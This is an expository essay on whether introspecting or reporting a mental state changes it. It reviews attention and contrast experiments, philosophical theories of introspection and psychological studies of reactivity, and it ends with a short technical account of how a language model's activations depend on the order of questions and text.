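Hermann von Helmholtz and William James thought that attention makes a sensation more intense. Gustav Fechner, who helped found the experimental study of sensation, disagreed. Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) tested this with small patches of light and dark stripes. They measured a patch's contrast as the difference in brightness between its lightest and darkest parts, divided by the sum of the two brightnesses, so faint stripes have low contrast.

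In each trial, a person stared at a point in the middle of a screen. A black dot flashed for 67 milliseconds, either at that point or just above where one of two patches was about to appear. After another 53 milliseconds, the patches appeared for 40 milliseconds, one on each side. The person had no time to look straight at either patch, but if the dot had flashed on one side, it had already drawn their attention there. They then said which way the patch with the higher contrast was tilted. The task seemed to be about tilt, but the researchers mainly wanted to know which patch the person had chosen. The dot did not indicate which patch had the higher contrast, and the researchers told people so.

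When the dot appeared in the middle, people judged the patches equal when they were equal. When it appeared near a patch, that patch seemed to have more contrast than it did. A patch with 3.5% contrast looked like one with 6%, and a patch with 6% looked like one with 8.5%. In a second experiment with higher-contrast stripes, 16% looked like 22%, and 22% like 28%.

You can't check this by looking at two patches printed side by side. Treue (2004) points out that anyone who compares them attends equally to both, which removes the effect.

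If the result is sound, attention can change a person's experience without making her report of it false. She may be right that the left patch looks stronger to her, even if it is not stronger on the screen.

### Did the patches look different?

Perhaps the dot affected only people's choices. Suppose two patches look alike and you have to pick one. If a dot has just flashed on the left, you may lean towards the left patch for that reason alone. An experimenter would then have to weaken the left patch to get you to choose each side equally often, just as she would if the dot had made it look stronger. Schneider and Malik (2021) argue in *A three-response task reveals how attention alters decision criteria but not appearance* that such comparisons therefore can't separate a change in appearance from a change in how people decide.

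Carrasco and colleagues had tried to rule out such a bias. When they left half a second between the dot and the patches, long enough for this kind of attention to fade, the dot made no systematic difference. They also asked ten people which patch looked *lower* in contrast. A bias towards the dot's side would have led them to choose the patch near the dot more often, but they chose it less often.

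That check doesn't exclude every bias. Prinzmetal, Long and Leonhardt replicated the original result, but suggested that when the stripes are almost too faint to see, the dot leads people to believe that something appeared next to it. People would then tend to pick that patch when asked for the stronger one and avoid it when asked for the weaker one. In support, they found that a dot shown *after* the patches had the same effect, and that the effect disappeared with stronger stripes. Carrasco's team had found the effect with stronger stripes too, so the two sets of results conflict.

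Schneider (2006) raised a different objection, that the flash itself changed how the nearby patch looked, independently of attention. Ling and Carrasco rejected this explanation in *Transient covert attention does alter appearance* (2007).

Later experimenters asked people different questions. In *Stimulus visibility and uncertainty mediate the influence of attention on response bias*, Itthipuripat, Chang and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge whether the patches were equal. Attention still changed how fainter patches looked, but its effect on stronger ones shrank. In *Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance*, Zhang, Cai and Zhou (2019) waited until the patches had gone before telling people whether to report the stronger or the weaker one, so that nobody could prepare an answer. Attention raised the apparent contrast of a faint patch from about 22% to about 27%, but lowered that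 of a strong patch from about 60% to about 52%.

Brain recordings suggest that both sides may be partly right. In *Dissociable Neural Mechanisms Underlie the Effects of Attention on Visual Appearance*, Itthipuripat, Phangwiwat and colleagues (2023) found that an early response over the visual cortex tracked changes in how strong the patches looked, while a separate brain rhythm best accounted for biased answers.

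The most useful recent evidence comes from a series of experiments in which nobody had to compare two patches. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) tested 505 people. They flashed either one faint patch or nothing, then asked people to turn a mouse wheel until another patch matched what they had seen. Sometimes they first flashed a dot nearby. In other conditions they showed a patch on 90% of trials, or took away more points for missing a patch than for reporting one that wasn't there.

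They then separated how often people set the contrast above zero from how high they set it when they did, which an average would have mixed together. Changing the points or the number of patches mostly made people more willing to set it above zero. The dot raised the contrast they set, as you would expect if it made the patch look stronger. People could still have misremembered the patch while turning the wheel, but a habit of choosing one side can't explain this result.

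Attention probably makes very faint stripes look stronger. For stripes that are easy to see, the evidence conflicts, and it does not support a general rule that attention makes experiences more intense.

These experiments also differ from introspection. The dot drew people's attention involuntarily. *Covert spatial attention is uniform across cardinal meridians despite differential adaptation* describes such involuntary attention as peaking after about 120 milliseconds and soon fading, whereas voluntary attention takes about 300 milliseconds to direct and can last for many seconds. Someone examining a stomach ache uses voluntary attention and directs it to a feeling instead of a place on a screen. The experiments with stripes show that attention can affect how something appears, but we can't use them to calculate how her attention affects her stomach ache.

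### What kind of change?

Even if attention changes an experience, the change may only add detail. When you attend to one leaf on a tree, you see its shape and colour more exactly than those of the leaves around it. Similarly, a woman may know only that her stomach hurts until she attends to the pain and finds that it is burning. The pain may have been burning all along, or it may have been only vague and started burning when she attended to it.

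Attention may also make the pain stronger. In either case she is still in pain and can still examine it. The original experience is gone only if a different one has replaced it, for example if Ruth listens to herself shouting at her sister and her fury gives way to embarrassment.

It isn't always clear which of these has happened. If Ruth's fury fades to irritation, you could say that her anger has weakened or that irritation has replaced fury. Having two words doesn't settle it, since "freezing" and "chilly" name different points on one temperature scale. To decide whether the fury is gone, we need an account of what makes an experience the one it is. Theories of introspection differ in how much they depend on such an account.

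### Armstrong's two states

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong argued that being angry and being aware of the anger are always distinct states, because a mental state can't be aware of itself "any more than a man can eat himself up". He thought that when introspection works, the anger causes the awareness. By "awareness" he meant only that the person acquires information about the anger.

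In Armstrong's theory, anger causes the awareness of it. That awareness may in turn interfere with the anger, but the theory doesn't require this. Similarly, smoke sets off a smoke alarm, but the alarm affects the fire only if someone has connected it to a sprinkler.

Armstrong discussed a remark by Wittgenstein, whose source he had lost, that people who set out to observe their own minds alter what happens there, and that "the whole point of observing is that you should not do this". This is very close to the non-intervention demand. Armstrong granted that careful scrutiny of a mental state often alters it, but he thought that the almost automatic awareness we usually have of our mental states normally does not. He saw the problem as a practical difficulty for some kinds of introspection.

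He also claimed that nobody could state the objection without assuming that people can observe their own minds, since Wittgenstein had to describe someone trying to do so. This is a poor argument, because people can attempt the impossible, as mathematicians did for centuries when they tried to square the circle. His main reply, which is better, is that how much a quick awareness of anger changes it is a question of fact, and the answer could be "hardly at all".

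Armstrong also asked what behaviour would show that a person was aware of being angry, and not merely angry. Part of his answer was that the person must be able to encourage or restrain the expression of the anger, for example by putting their head in cold water. If Ruth notices her fury and calms herself by going outside, she has changed the state she noticed. On Armstrong's view, calming herself is evidence that she noticed it.

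A drawback of the theory is that it allows people to be wrong about their own mental states. Armstrong accepted that someone might be afraid and mistake the fear for anger. Under the theory, a person could also seem to find a pain when they have none, which acquaintance theorists think is impossible.

### Gertler's containment

Brie Gertler rules that out. As Giustina explains, Gertler holds that the awareness *embeds* the experience, making the experience part of the awareness. You can't have the awareness without the experience, but the reverse is possible, so your stomach ache can begin before you attend to it and continue after you stop. Gertler adds that the awareness has to refer to what the experience is like, and has to do so partly because it contains the experience.

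Even if your awareness of an experience contains the experience itself, you may not know what the experience was like before you attended to it. If attending to your stomach ache makes it twice as strong, your awareness contains the stronger ache, and you may still have no idea how bad it was a moment ago.

It is also hard to get from the awareness to a report. Beliefs seem to consist of concepts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how a belief could have a pain as a part. David Chalmers, who accepts that some beliefs contain experiences, concedes that such a belief lasts only as long as the experience and so has limited use in speech. A patient who describes yesterday's stomach ache to a doctor needs a different belief about it, which could be false.

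Giustina raises a different objection to Gertler's definition, which describes dependence in only one direction. She argues that once you attend to a pain, it depends on your awareness too, because it would not stand out as it does if you weren't attending to it. A defender of Gertler could answer that the awareness merely causes the pain to stand out. Giustina thinks this answer works for changes in intensity, which attention may or may not cause. But when you introspect a pain, she says, its standing out in that way *consists* in your attending to it, which is a closer connection than cause and effect.

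She objects that Gertler's theory doesn't explain why such a change happens every time, or how introspection is possible in spite of it. She doesn't claim that the theory is inconsistent with such changes, which would be a more serious problem. Gertler could perhaps take the missing explanation from a general theory of attention.

### Giustina's integration account

Giustina builds the explanation into the theory. She starts by distinguishing three ways experiences can differ in how they feel. They can differ in quality, as a pain differs from the look of something red; in degree, for example in how intense or clear they are; and in how they relate to other experiences, as when the sound of the saxophone stands out more than the sound of the piano.

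She then assumes that all of an experience's qualities are essential to it, and that nothing else is. Without those qualities, it would not be the same experience. Its intensity, clarity and prominence are accidental, meaning they can change while the experience continues. Her example is a stomach ache that gets steadily worse. We think of it as one stomach ache, not a rapid series of very short ones, each slightly stronger than the last.

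With this in place, she says that you introspect an experience when you are in an introspective state that meets five conditions:

1. The experience is a part of the introspective state, but not the whole of it.
2. The introspective state inherits all the essential properties of the experience.
3. Some of the accidental ways the experience feels depend on the introspective state.
4. The introspective state refers to the experience.
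5. It refers to the experience partly because it contains it and inherits its essential properties.

You cannot introspect a pain that isn't there, because the pain is part of the introspective state and passes its essential properties on to it. The introspective state is painful only because it contains the pain, so it could not exist without the pain. You might still misjudge what the pain is like.

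Giustina requires reference because the other relations can hold without introspection. Your whole experience at the concert contains your stomach ache, and if the band suddenly stops playing, the ache may stand out more. But the whole experience isn't *about* the ache. Thinking "whatever else I'm feeling while I hear this saxophone" wouldn't be enough either, because that thought picks out the ache by description while you attend to the music. Giustina therefore requires the reference to come partly from containing the experience.

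Giustina's theory differs from Gertler's in requiring that some accidental features of an experience depend on the introspective state. This explains why introspection always changes an experience, since attending to a pain makes it stand out more. Because standing out is an accidental feature, the pain you examine is the same pain you had before. Brentano thought that a man who tried to observe his raging anger would lose the anger he wanted to observe. On Giustina's account, he still has it, though it may be weaker.

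This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption about which properties are essential, which Giustina admits is "mostly stipulative". If everything about how an experience feels is essential to it, and she is right that attention always makes an experience stand out more, then introspection always destroys its target. If quality and degree are essential but relations to other experiences are not, then a pain might survive merely standing out more than the music, but not getting sharper. Her example of the worsening stomach ache is a good reason to prefer her assumption for pains. It is less convincing for fury, where a large enough drop in intensity may leave something nobody would call fury.

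Her treatment of detail creates a further difficulty. She counts burning painfulness as a quality, and therefore as essential. But she also says that attention can make an experience more definite, as crimson is more definite than red. If attention turns a vague pain into a burning one, the pain seems to have gained a quality, and by her rule it is then a different pain. She could reply that it was burning all along and has only become clearer, though it isn't obvious how anyone could tell. Or she could say that only some qualities are essential, but she rejects that option as somewhat arbitrary.

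Whether the original experience survives observation also matters less to the accuracy of a report than the debate suggests. If Ruth's fury falls sharply when she examines it, she may misreport how strong it was, even if it is the same anger throughout. She may also remember the original anger correctly even if a new one has replaced it. Giustina thinks the only unavoidable change is in how much an experience stands out, which would seldom make a report inaccurate unless the report was that a feeling was in the background.

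### Making up your mind

Some questions about your own mind don't seem to require looking inward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gareth Evans's example of being asked whether you think there will be a third world war. To answer, you think about the world, just as you would if asked whether there will be one.

Richard Moran argues that we normally learn what we believe, want or intend by considering the matter afresh and coming to a decision. We usually do believe what we decide is true, and intend what we decide to do, so we can then truthfully state the belief or intention. Suppose a solicitor asks Ruth whether she intends to claim her mother's piano. Until then, she has only felt that her sister shouldn't have it. She thinks about the size of her flat and who would play the piano, forms the intention to claim it, and says, "Yes, I intend to claim it."

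Victoria McGeer describes a slower process, in which calling yourself something helps you become it. Someone who announces that she is a committed vegetarian leads other people to expect her to act like one, which gives her a reason to do so. McGeer compares her to the driver of a car, who can say where it is going and then take it there, whereas a passenger has to work out the destination.

Ruth wasn't trying to observe anything when she answered the solicitor, so her answer is not a failed observation. Moran describes a different kind of self-knowledge, one that comes from deciding, and it would be odd to complain that the decision changed her mind. For the same reason, this kind of self-knowledge doesn't meet the common requirement that introspection detect something already there.

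If Ruth's sister wanted to know whether Ruth had been planning to take the piano all along, the same answer would be poor evidence, because the question helped to produce the intention. The question interferes with what the sister wants to find out, but this isn't a problem for the solicitor, who only needs to know what Ruth intends now.

Deciding also works only for states that are up to us. Ruth can't find out whether she has a toothache by considering whether she ought to have one. Anger is a harder case, because reasons influence it but don't always control it. She may conclude that her sister meant no insult and say she isn't angry while still slamming cupboard doors.

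Even belief can lag behind a person's decision about what is true. Armstrong described receiving unwelcome information, examining himself to see whether he had fully accepted it, and realising that part of his mind had rejected it. Ruth has seen her mother's death certificate and would say without hesitation that she believes her mother is dead. She might still catch herself reaching for the telephone on Sunday evening to call her. Thinking harder about the certificate wouldn't have shown Ruth that part of her hadn't accepted the death, because that is a fact about Ruth herself.

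## What do experiments show about the effect of reporting on the mind?

Like Brentano, Giustina expects anger to weaken when you attend to it. You could test this by provoking two groups in the same way, asking only one how they feel, and then comparing the groups. Psychologists use "reactivity" to mean any change in thought, feeling or behaviour that a measurement causes. They have looked for it in anger, problem-solving, memory and pleasure, and the results vary widely.

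### Asking angry people how they feel

Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, made people angry in a laboratory and asked only some of them about it. They analysed results from 102 people, who all counted backwards from five-digit numbers in steps of seven or thirteen. An evaluator tried to make one group angry by criticising them over an intercom while sounding annoyed and incompetent. To make another group ashamed, the evaluator gave the same criticism in a warm, matter-of-fact voice, so that they would have nobody to blame but themselves. The rest worked alone with a computer and received no criticism.

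Half of the people in each group filled in a questionnaire about their feelings before the counting task and again after it. They rated fourteen feelings, including annoyance, shame and calm, and said how far they agreed with ten statements such as "I am losing my temper". The other half answered the same number of questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam. Everyone then repeated lists of digits backwards for an experimenter who spoke in a neutral tone. Kassam and Mendes compared how people's hearts and blood vessels behaved during this last task with how they had behaved while people sat quietly at the start.

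Among the people who had been through the annoying criticism, the heart's output rose by 1.74 litres of blood a minute in those who had answered questions about technology, but by only 0.35 litres in those who had reported their feelings. This is a large effect, roughly 1.2 standard deviations when calculated from the test statistic. Among the same people, blood vessels tightened in those who had reported their feelings and relaxed in those who hadn't. Reporting made no detectable difference to either measure in the ashamed group or in the people who had worked alone.

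The angry people who reported seem to have stayed angry, but with a different bodily reaction. Two people who watched silent videos of the participants saw no less anger in those who had reported, and those who had reported disliked the evaluator just as much. Across all three groups, heart rate rose less in people who reported, by about 8 beats a minute instead of 11, but psychologists associate low cardiac output and tight blood vessels with feeling threatened, not with calm.

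Kassam and Mendes suspect that the questionnaire made angry people ruminate on the provocation. This could explain why it didn't affect ashamed people, who were presumably already dwelling on themselves. The researchers did not test this idea, and they mention others, such as that people find it more embarrassing to admit to anger.

Each combination of mood and questionnaire had only 15 to 19 people. Experiments with groups that small miss a moderate effect more often than not, so reporting may change shame as well. Large effects in small groups also tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment with more people. The blood-vessel results are even less certain, because some blood pressure readings were lost, leaving only 71 people.

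The experiment also can't separate the effect of observing anger from the effect of expecting to observe it. The people who reported had answered the same questions before anyone provoked them, so they may have been monitoring their anger throughout. If so, the premeditation Hume worried about would explain the result just as well as Brentano's law does.

It isn't clear how the body reacts to anger when people aren't asked to report their emotions. Earlier studies had usually found that anger raises the heart's output, which matches the reaction of the people who answered questions about webcams. But Kassam and Mendes point out that few of those studies had measured both the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels, and that many had asked people to report their emotions. What psychologists know about the physiology of anger may therefore partly reflect the effects of reporting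 it.

### Naming the emotion on a face

Talking therapies are commonly based on the idea that putting a feeling into words makes it easier to bear. In *Putting Feelings Into Words* (2007), Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues looked for a mechanism by scanning the brains of 30 people as they viewed photographs of faces. Four out of five faces showed fear or anger. In some blocks of trials, participants chose a word for the emotion, such as "scared" or "angry". In others, they chose a name that suited the gender of the person in the photograph, or just viewed the faces.

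The researchers concentrated on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to emotional images. It was less active when people chose a word for the emotion than when they chose a name or only looked. Choosing an emotion word took longer than choosing a name, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result.

The comparison between labelling an emotion and choosing a name matters most, because both tasks involve picking a word for a single face. The difference between them is only just statistically significant. Lieberman and colleagues give its effect size as 0.79, but the average drop in amygdala activity was only about 0.4 of the standard deviation of the drops across the 30 people. The amygdala was still more active during emotion labelling than when people matched plain shapes, so labelling reduced its response without abolishing it.

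The right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was more active when people labelled emotions than when they chose names. People with a bigger increase there tended to have a bigger drop in amygdala activity (correlation −0.51). The researchers suggest that the prefrontal region reduces amygdala activity through a third region between them. That is anatomically plausible, but a correlation across 30 people can't show which region affected which.

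Participants in the experiment named the expression on a stranger's face, which a person can do without feeling anything. They didn't put their own feelings into words, despite the paper's title. The result may show how emotion words affect the brain's response to an upsetting picture, and it is a reason to suspect that saying "I'm livid" would have a similar effect, but it isn't evidence about introspection.

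Some evidence points the other way. Kassam and Mendes describe older experiments in which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver made people more aware of themselves, in some cases by putting a mirror in the room. People behaved more aggressively when they became more aware of their anger, and were more reluctant to approach a snake when they became more aware of their fear. If Ruth becomes more aware of her fury during the quarrel, she might stop shouting or become more aggressive.

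### Thinking aloud

Comte thought that nobody could reason and watch himself reason at the same time. Many psychologists have tested something close to this by asking people to say what they are thinking while they solve a problem. They can then compare these people's scores with those of people who solved the same problem in silence.

In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon predicted that the effect of reporting thoughts during a task would depend on what people had to say. If people only voice thoughts they are having anyway, their performance should stay the same. But if they have to explain themselves, they must come up with explanations they would not otherwise have thought of, which should change how they do the task.

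Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, review the evidence on thinking aloud and other ways of getting people to report on their own thinking. They cite a meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies with nearly 3,500 participants and covered 94 comparisons between people who spoke and people who worked silently. People who only voiced their thoughts did no better or worse than silent people, while those who had to explain their thoughts did better. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which means that thinking aloud accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in scores. Both kinds of speaking tended to make people slower, which is almost exactly what you would expect from Mill's reply to Comte.

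The average hides some exceptions. Double and Birney describe an experiment with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out which piece completes a pattern. Older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on average, while younger adults gained nothing. Thinking aloud didn't help the older adults with mental multiplication or the other tasks in the study. The researchers had guessed that thinking aloud would help older adults ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence of this.

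Equal scores also don't prove that people had the same thoughts. A woman working silently might multiply 18 by 25 by dividing 1,800 by four. If she were talking, she might find it easier to multiply 20 by 25 and subtract 50. She would get 450 either way, so her score wouldn't show that talking had changed her method. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence that people can report their thinking without impairing it, but weaker evidence that reporting leaves the thinking unchanged.

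### How confident are you?

In many experiments, a person reports only how sure she is that each answer is right after giving it, which is much less than reporting a stream of thoughts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts this as introspection, which it defines as the explicit part of keeping track of one's own mental processes.

In Double and Birney's experiment with students, those who rated their confidence after every pattern puzzle solved more puzzles than those who didn't, and took no longer. The researchers then repeated the experiment with older adults, after first asking them how good they thought they were at reasoning. Rating helped people who thought well of their own reasoning and harmed those who didn't, even after controlling for differences in ability.

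On average, the older adults who gave ratings scored no differently from those who didn't, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Double and Birney therefore warn that equal group averages don't rule out reactivity. The warning also applies to the meta-analysis of thinking aloud, though gains and losses would be rather unlikely to balance closely enough to produce an average near zero over 94 studies.

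The ratings seem to have affected people's reasoning largely through the word "confident", rather than by making them look inward. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), Double and Birney had people rate how sure they were that two squares were the same colour, which had nothing to do with the puzzles. This affected their puzzle-solving too, but only if the question contained the word "confident". When ordinary confidence ratings instead asked how likely it was that an answer was right, most of the effect went away.

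So the word seems to have reminded people of what they already believed about their abilities. Someone who thinks she is good at puzzles may then try harder, and someone who thinks she is hopeless at them may give up. Neither has to examine her own reasoning for this to happen.

Reporting involves more than introspection, which complicates every experiment that compares people who report with people who don't. Somebody who reports has usually read a question, thought about herself in the terms it suggests, chosen an answer and shown it to a stranger. The questionnaire for angry people included the statement "I feel small", which might well affect a person who had just been told off, whether or not she examined her feelings before answering.

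Rating one's confidence often does not affect performance. A three-year study of 795 schoolchildren, *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?* (2024), found evidence that rating their confidence did not change how well they did in tests. Confidence ratings also seem to have little effect on simple perceptual tasks. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (2024), ratings that people gave after deciding what they had seen affected neither the speed nor the accuracy of their decisions. Earlier studies found that such ratings slowed people down, with little or no effect on accuracy.

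Rating one's confidence during a task can also interfere with later self-assessment. Double and Birney asked people to predict how they would do on a reasoning test, and to estimate afterwards how they had done. People who had rated their confidence throughout the test gave final estimates that were less accurate and closer to their original predictions. The ratings seem to have directed their attention to what they already believed about themselves.

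### Will you remember this?

Psychologists who study memory often ask people to predict what they will remember. In a typical experiment, people see pairs of words, some related, like "needle" and "thread", and some unrelated, like "needle" and "cabbage". After each pair, they rate how likely they are to remember the second word when they see the first again. Psychologists call this rating a judgement of learning.

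*Do Judgments of Learning Impair Recall When Uninformative Cues Are Salient?* (2023) reports a meta-analysis of these experiments. Making the judgements had no significant effect on memory overall. But it improved memory for related pairs by 0.32 standard deviations, which would put about 63% of the people who made judgements above the average of those who didn't. It had no effect on memory for unrelated pairs.

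One explanation is that people judge a pair like "needle" and "thread" by thinking about the connection between the words, which helps them remember it. "Needle" and "cabbage" have no such connection. This may not be the whole explanation, because in some experiments, making judgements worsened memory for unrelated pairs. In one series, this happened only when people could choose how long to study each pair, perhaps because they spent more of their time on the easy pairs. Ingendahl and Undorf (2026), in *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?*, still describe the mechanisms as poorly understood.

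The effects extend beyond word pairs. *Judgments of learning impair rule-based discovery* (Double, Tran and Goldwater, 2025) found that making these judgements can make it harder for people to discover a rule for themselves. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* (2026) found that people who make them more often choose to study the material again. This would be sensible in ordinary life, since a student who asks herself whether she knows her irregular verbs and realises that she doesn't ought to go back to them.

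Making a judgement of learning can make that judgement false. Suppose a student says she has a 60% chance of remembering "thread", which would have been right if nobody had asked her. If thinking about the question raises her chance to 70%, her answer is now too low for her, but it is still a good estimate for other students who studied the pair without making a judgement. By contrast, when Ruth checks her irritation on the telephone and reports what is left of it, she is right about herself but may be wrong about people who don't check.

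This kind of reactivity can also mislead researchers who aren't studying introspection. Double and Birney mention an experiment in which people remembered words better when they were printed in a very small font, but only if they didn't have to judge their own learning. A psychologist who always asked for such judgements would have concluded that the small font made no difference. Double and Birney recommend running experiments both with and without the judgements.

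### Monitoring your happiness

Ryle thought that nobody could coolly examine a convulsion of merriment. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, cite an experiment on milder merriment, in which people who had to scrutinise their own amusement found cartoons less funny. They also ran their own experiment with music.

They chose Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* because it is complex and discordant, and people might not be sure whether they were enjoying it. Some people simply listened. Others had to try to feel as happy as possible, monitor their happiness by continually adjusting a movable scale, or do both. Before and after the music, everyone rated their happiness and mood on nine-point scales and adjusted a drawing of a face between a frown and a smile.

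Schooler and colleagues report that monitoring reduced happiness on both the numerical scale and the drawing of the face. Trying to be happy mainly lowered people's ratings of their mood. The researchers call these findings preliminary and in need of replication, and their account of the experiment omits the number of participants.

Schooler and colleagues also suggest that people who monitored their happiness may have enjoyed the music as much as everyone else, but been more aware of how little they were enjoying it. People who only listened may have reasoned afterwards that the music must have made them happier. If so, monitoring made people's reports more accurate. Schooler and colleagues admit that they can't tell which explanation is right, because their only evidence of how happy people were is what those people reported.

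Research on pain raises the same problem. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ariely gave people painful stimuli that grew stronger or weaker over time. Everyone gave the pain an overall rating afterwards, and half also rated it continuously while it lasted. Their overall ratings depended less on how the pain had risen and fallen than those of the other half. Continuous rating may have dulled the changes in the pain, or it may have left the pain unchanged and given people a set of numbers to average, so that they no longer needed to remember how it had felt.

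### Explaining why you like the jam

People who explain their thinking while solving problems tend to do better than people who work in silence. But explaining a preference seems to make people's judgments worse. In an experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, people tasted five strawberry jams and then rated them, some after listing their reasons for liking or disliking each one. The ratings of people who gave no reasons agreed fairly well with those of expert tasters (a correlation of 0.56), but the ratings of people who gave reasons hardly agreed with the experts' (0.16).

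Disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't necessarily a mistake. Perhaps listing reasons changed how the jams tasted to people, and their ratings accurately described what they tasted. So Wilson and his colleagues did another experiment, in which people rated art posters and chose one to take home. Two weeks later, the people who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice and less likely to have hung it up. Schooler and colleagues conclude that analysing reasons had temporarily obscured what people liked, which left them with a less satisfying poster once the effect wore off.

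In a study of relationships, people who analysed the reasons for their feelings about a partner were worse at predicting how they would later rate the relationship. But if they had to give a rating within about three seconds after doing the analysis, their ratings predicted the later ones as well as those of people who had analysed nothing. If the analysis had destroyed or replaced their original feelings, hurrying should not have brought them back. It seems the feelings were still there, and without the time limit people had been reporting their reasons instead.

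In these cases the mental state may have survived while the report of it got worse. Ryle's critics and defenders both tend to overlook this possibility because they focus on whether the feeling survives being observed.

Schooler and colleagues mention that describing faces and tastes in words can also disrupt people's ability to recognise them. Untrained wine drinkers who describe a wine find it harder to recognise later, but trained experts don't. This gives some support to Titchener's view that practice would let people take notes on their experience without disturbing it. It is unclear whether practice would help with anger, since there are no standard examples of anger to practise on.

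### Getting ready to report

Wundt warned that merely intending to observe a mental process could change it. Brain recordings are well suited to testing this because they can pick up brain activity before a person says anything.

In *The electrophysiology of introspection*, Overgaard, Koivisto and colleagues (2006) recorded electrical responses from people's scalps while those people tried to detect a stimulus that a second image made hard to see. The researchers asked them to introspect in some conditions but not in others. The responses differed between these conditions, both in early processing that the researchers describe as preconscious and in later processing that they associate with consciousness.

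The difference in early processing is more interesting because it suggests that people who are ready to introspect take in the stimulus differently, before they have any experience of it to examine. But Overgaard and colleagues were testing whether introspective states differ from other states, and their results don't show that the stimulus looked any different. Introspecting requires extra brain activity, which an electrode would detect even if the experience stayed the same.

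*Probing for Intentions* (2019) found something similar for voluntary movement. Certain brain rhythms normally start to weaken about two seconds before a person moves. In recordings from 16 people, they weakened more when the person knew they would have to answer a question about their intention afterwards. The answer can't have caused this, since it came after the movement, but expecting to answer could have. People also had to press a button a second time to answer, and preparing for this may have contributed to the difference.

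### What the silent group felt

Suppose a researcher has 200 people make the same tedious telephone call and asks half of them during the call how irritated they are. To find out whether asking changed their irritation, she needs to know how irritated the other hundred were. She can't ask them during the call, because she would then have no group that hadn't been asked.

An experimenter can compare people who report their irritation with a silent control group by recording how soon they hang up, how loudly they speak and how fast their hearts beat. If the two groups differ, something about the reporting made a difference. If they don't, reporting might still have made people less irritated, because a change in feeling need not affect behaviour or the body.

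The angry people in Kassam and Mendes's experiment had different bodily reactions depending on whether they reported their feelings, but this doesn't show how their anger felt. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* (2024) recommends against inferring people's feelings from physiology or facial expressions, and describes self-report as the most direct measure of what they feel. If that is right, the best way to detect a change in feeling is self-report, which researchers suspect of causing the change.

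One way around this is to ask the silent group afterwards, as Schooler and colleagues did with their listeners. But the answers then depend on people's memories and on their theories about how music affects them.

A researcher could also vary how often people report. Kassam and Mendes mention a study in which more frequent reports of happiness lowered later reported happiness, though only among people who were prone to depression or high in neuroticism. Suppose callers rate their irritation on a ten-point scale, and their final ratings average 5.0 if they report once, 4.6 if they report twice and 4.2 if they report three times. Each additional report seems to lower irritation by 0.4, so callers who never reported would presumably have been at about 5.4. This assumes that the first report has the same effect as later ones. If the first report lowered irritation much more than the others, because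 it was what made callers notice their irritation, the true figure could be much higher than 5.4.

Feelings may change in ways that these experiments can't detect. This possibility isn't evidence that they do change, and it would be unfair to a person with a toothache to assume that every report of the pain has altered it in some way that nobody can find.

### Voicing a feeling and examining it

Researchers have found the clearest signs of interference when angry people filled in a long questionnaire and when people had to give reasons for their tastes. They have found a small amount when people judge whether they will remember related words, and usually none when people merely voice their thoughts or rate their confidence in what they have just seen. This fits Wundt's view that observation disturbs emotions more than simple perceptions.

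But the experiments don't test that view fairly, because they required more demanding reports of emotions than of calm thinking. The people doing puzzles only had to say what was passing through their minds. The angry people had to rate fourteen feelings and respond to ten statements about themselves, twice. The questionnaire may have had a large effect because it was long, or because anger is easily disturbed. To find out, someone would have to compare angry people who say a few words about how they feel with others who complete the full questionnaire and others who report nothing.

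Research on thinking aloud gives some reason to expect that the few words would affect Ruth's state of mind less than a detailed account would. When she yells "I'm absolutely livid", she is voicing a thought she already had, as people do when they think aloud. Ryle would have called this an expression of her fury. If she had to stop and work out how livid she was, in what way and why, she would need thoughts that the quarrel had not prompted, and Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that these would change what was going on in her mind.

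## Can a language model's reports about its own states count as evidence?

Nobody can find out how furious Ruth would have been if she had kept quiet, because each quarrel happens only once. But a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, can process the same text twice. Researchers can ask about its internal state on only one run, then compare that state across the two runs. "Internal state" here means the numbers, called activations, that the model computes as it processes text. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

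A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, which can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each list.

A question placed before a passage can change all the activations that follow, but one placed after the passage can't change the passage's activations. The model computes new activations for the later question, and these draw on the passage's activations.

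### "Piano sold. Sad?"

Imagine a simple model that computes one number, called an activation, for each word. The activation is the word's starting number plus half the activation of the word before it. The starting numbers are 2 and 4 for the passage "Piano sold" and 6 for the question "Sad?".

| What the model reads | "Piano" | "sold" | "Sad?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage alone | 2 | 5 | – |
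| The passage, then the question | 2 | 5 | 8.5 |
| The question, then the passage | 5 | 6.5 | 6 |

Asking the question before the passage raises the activations for the passage from 2 and 5 to 5 and 6.5, but asking it afterward doesn't change them.

When the question comes after the passage, the model meets the non-intervention demand for the passage, but its answer can still be wrong. It could give an irrelevant answer, such as "Tuesday", and the passage's activations would still be 2 and 5. Answering afterward resembles retrospection. Unlike memories, the earlier activations don't fade, but the model can still fail to use them.

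Only the passage is safe from interference, though. If you ask a model what it is thinking about now, the activations for your question are part of the state you are asking about. The model's answer also becomes part of the text, so once it has produced "I feel calm", the activations for "calm" can influence what comes next.

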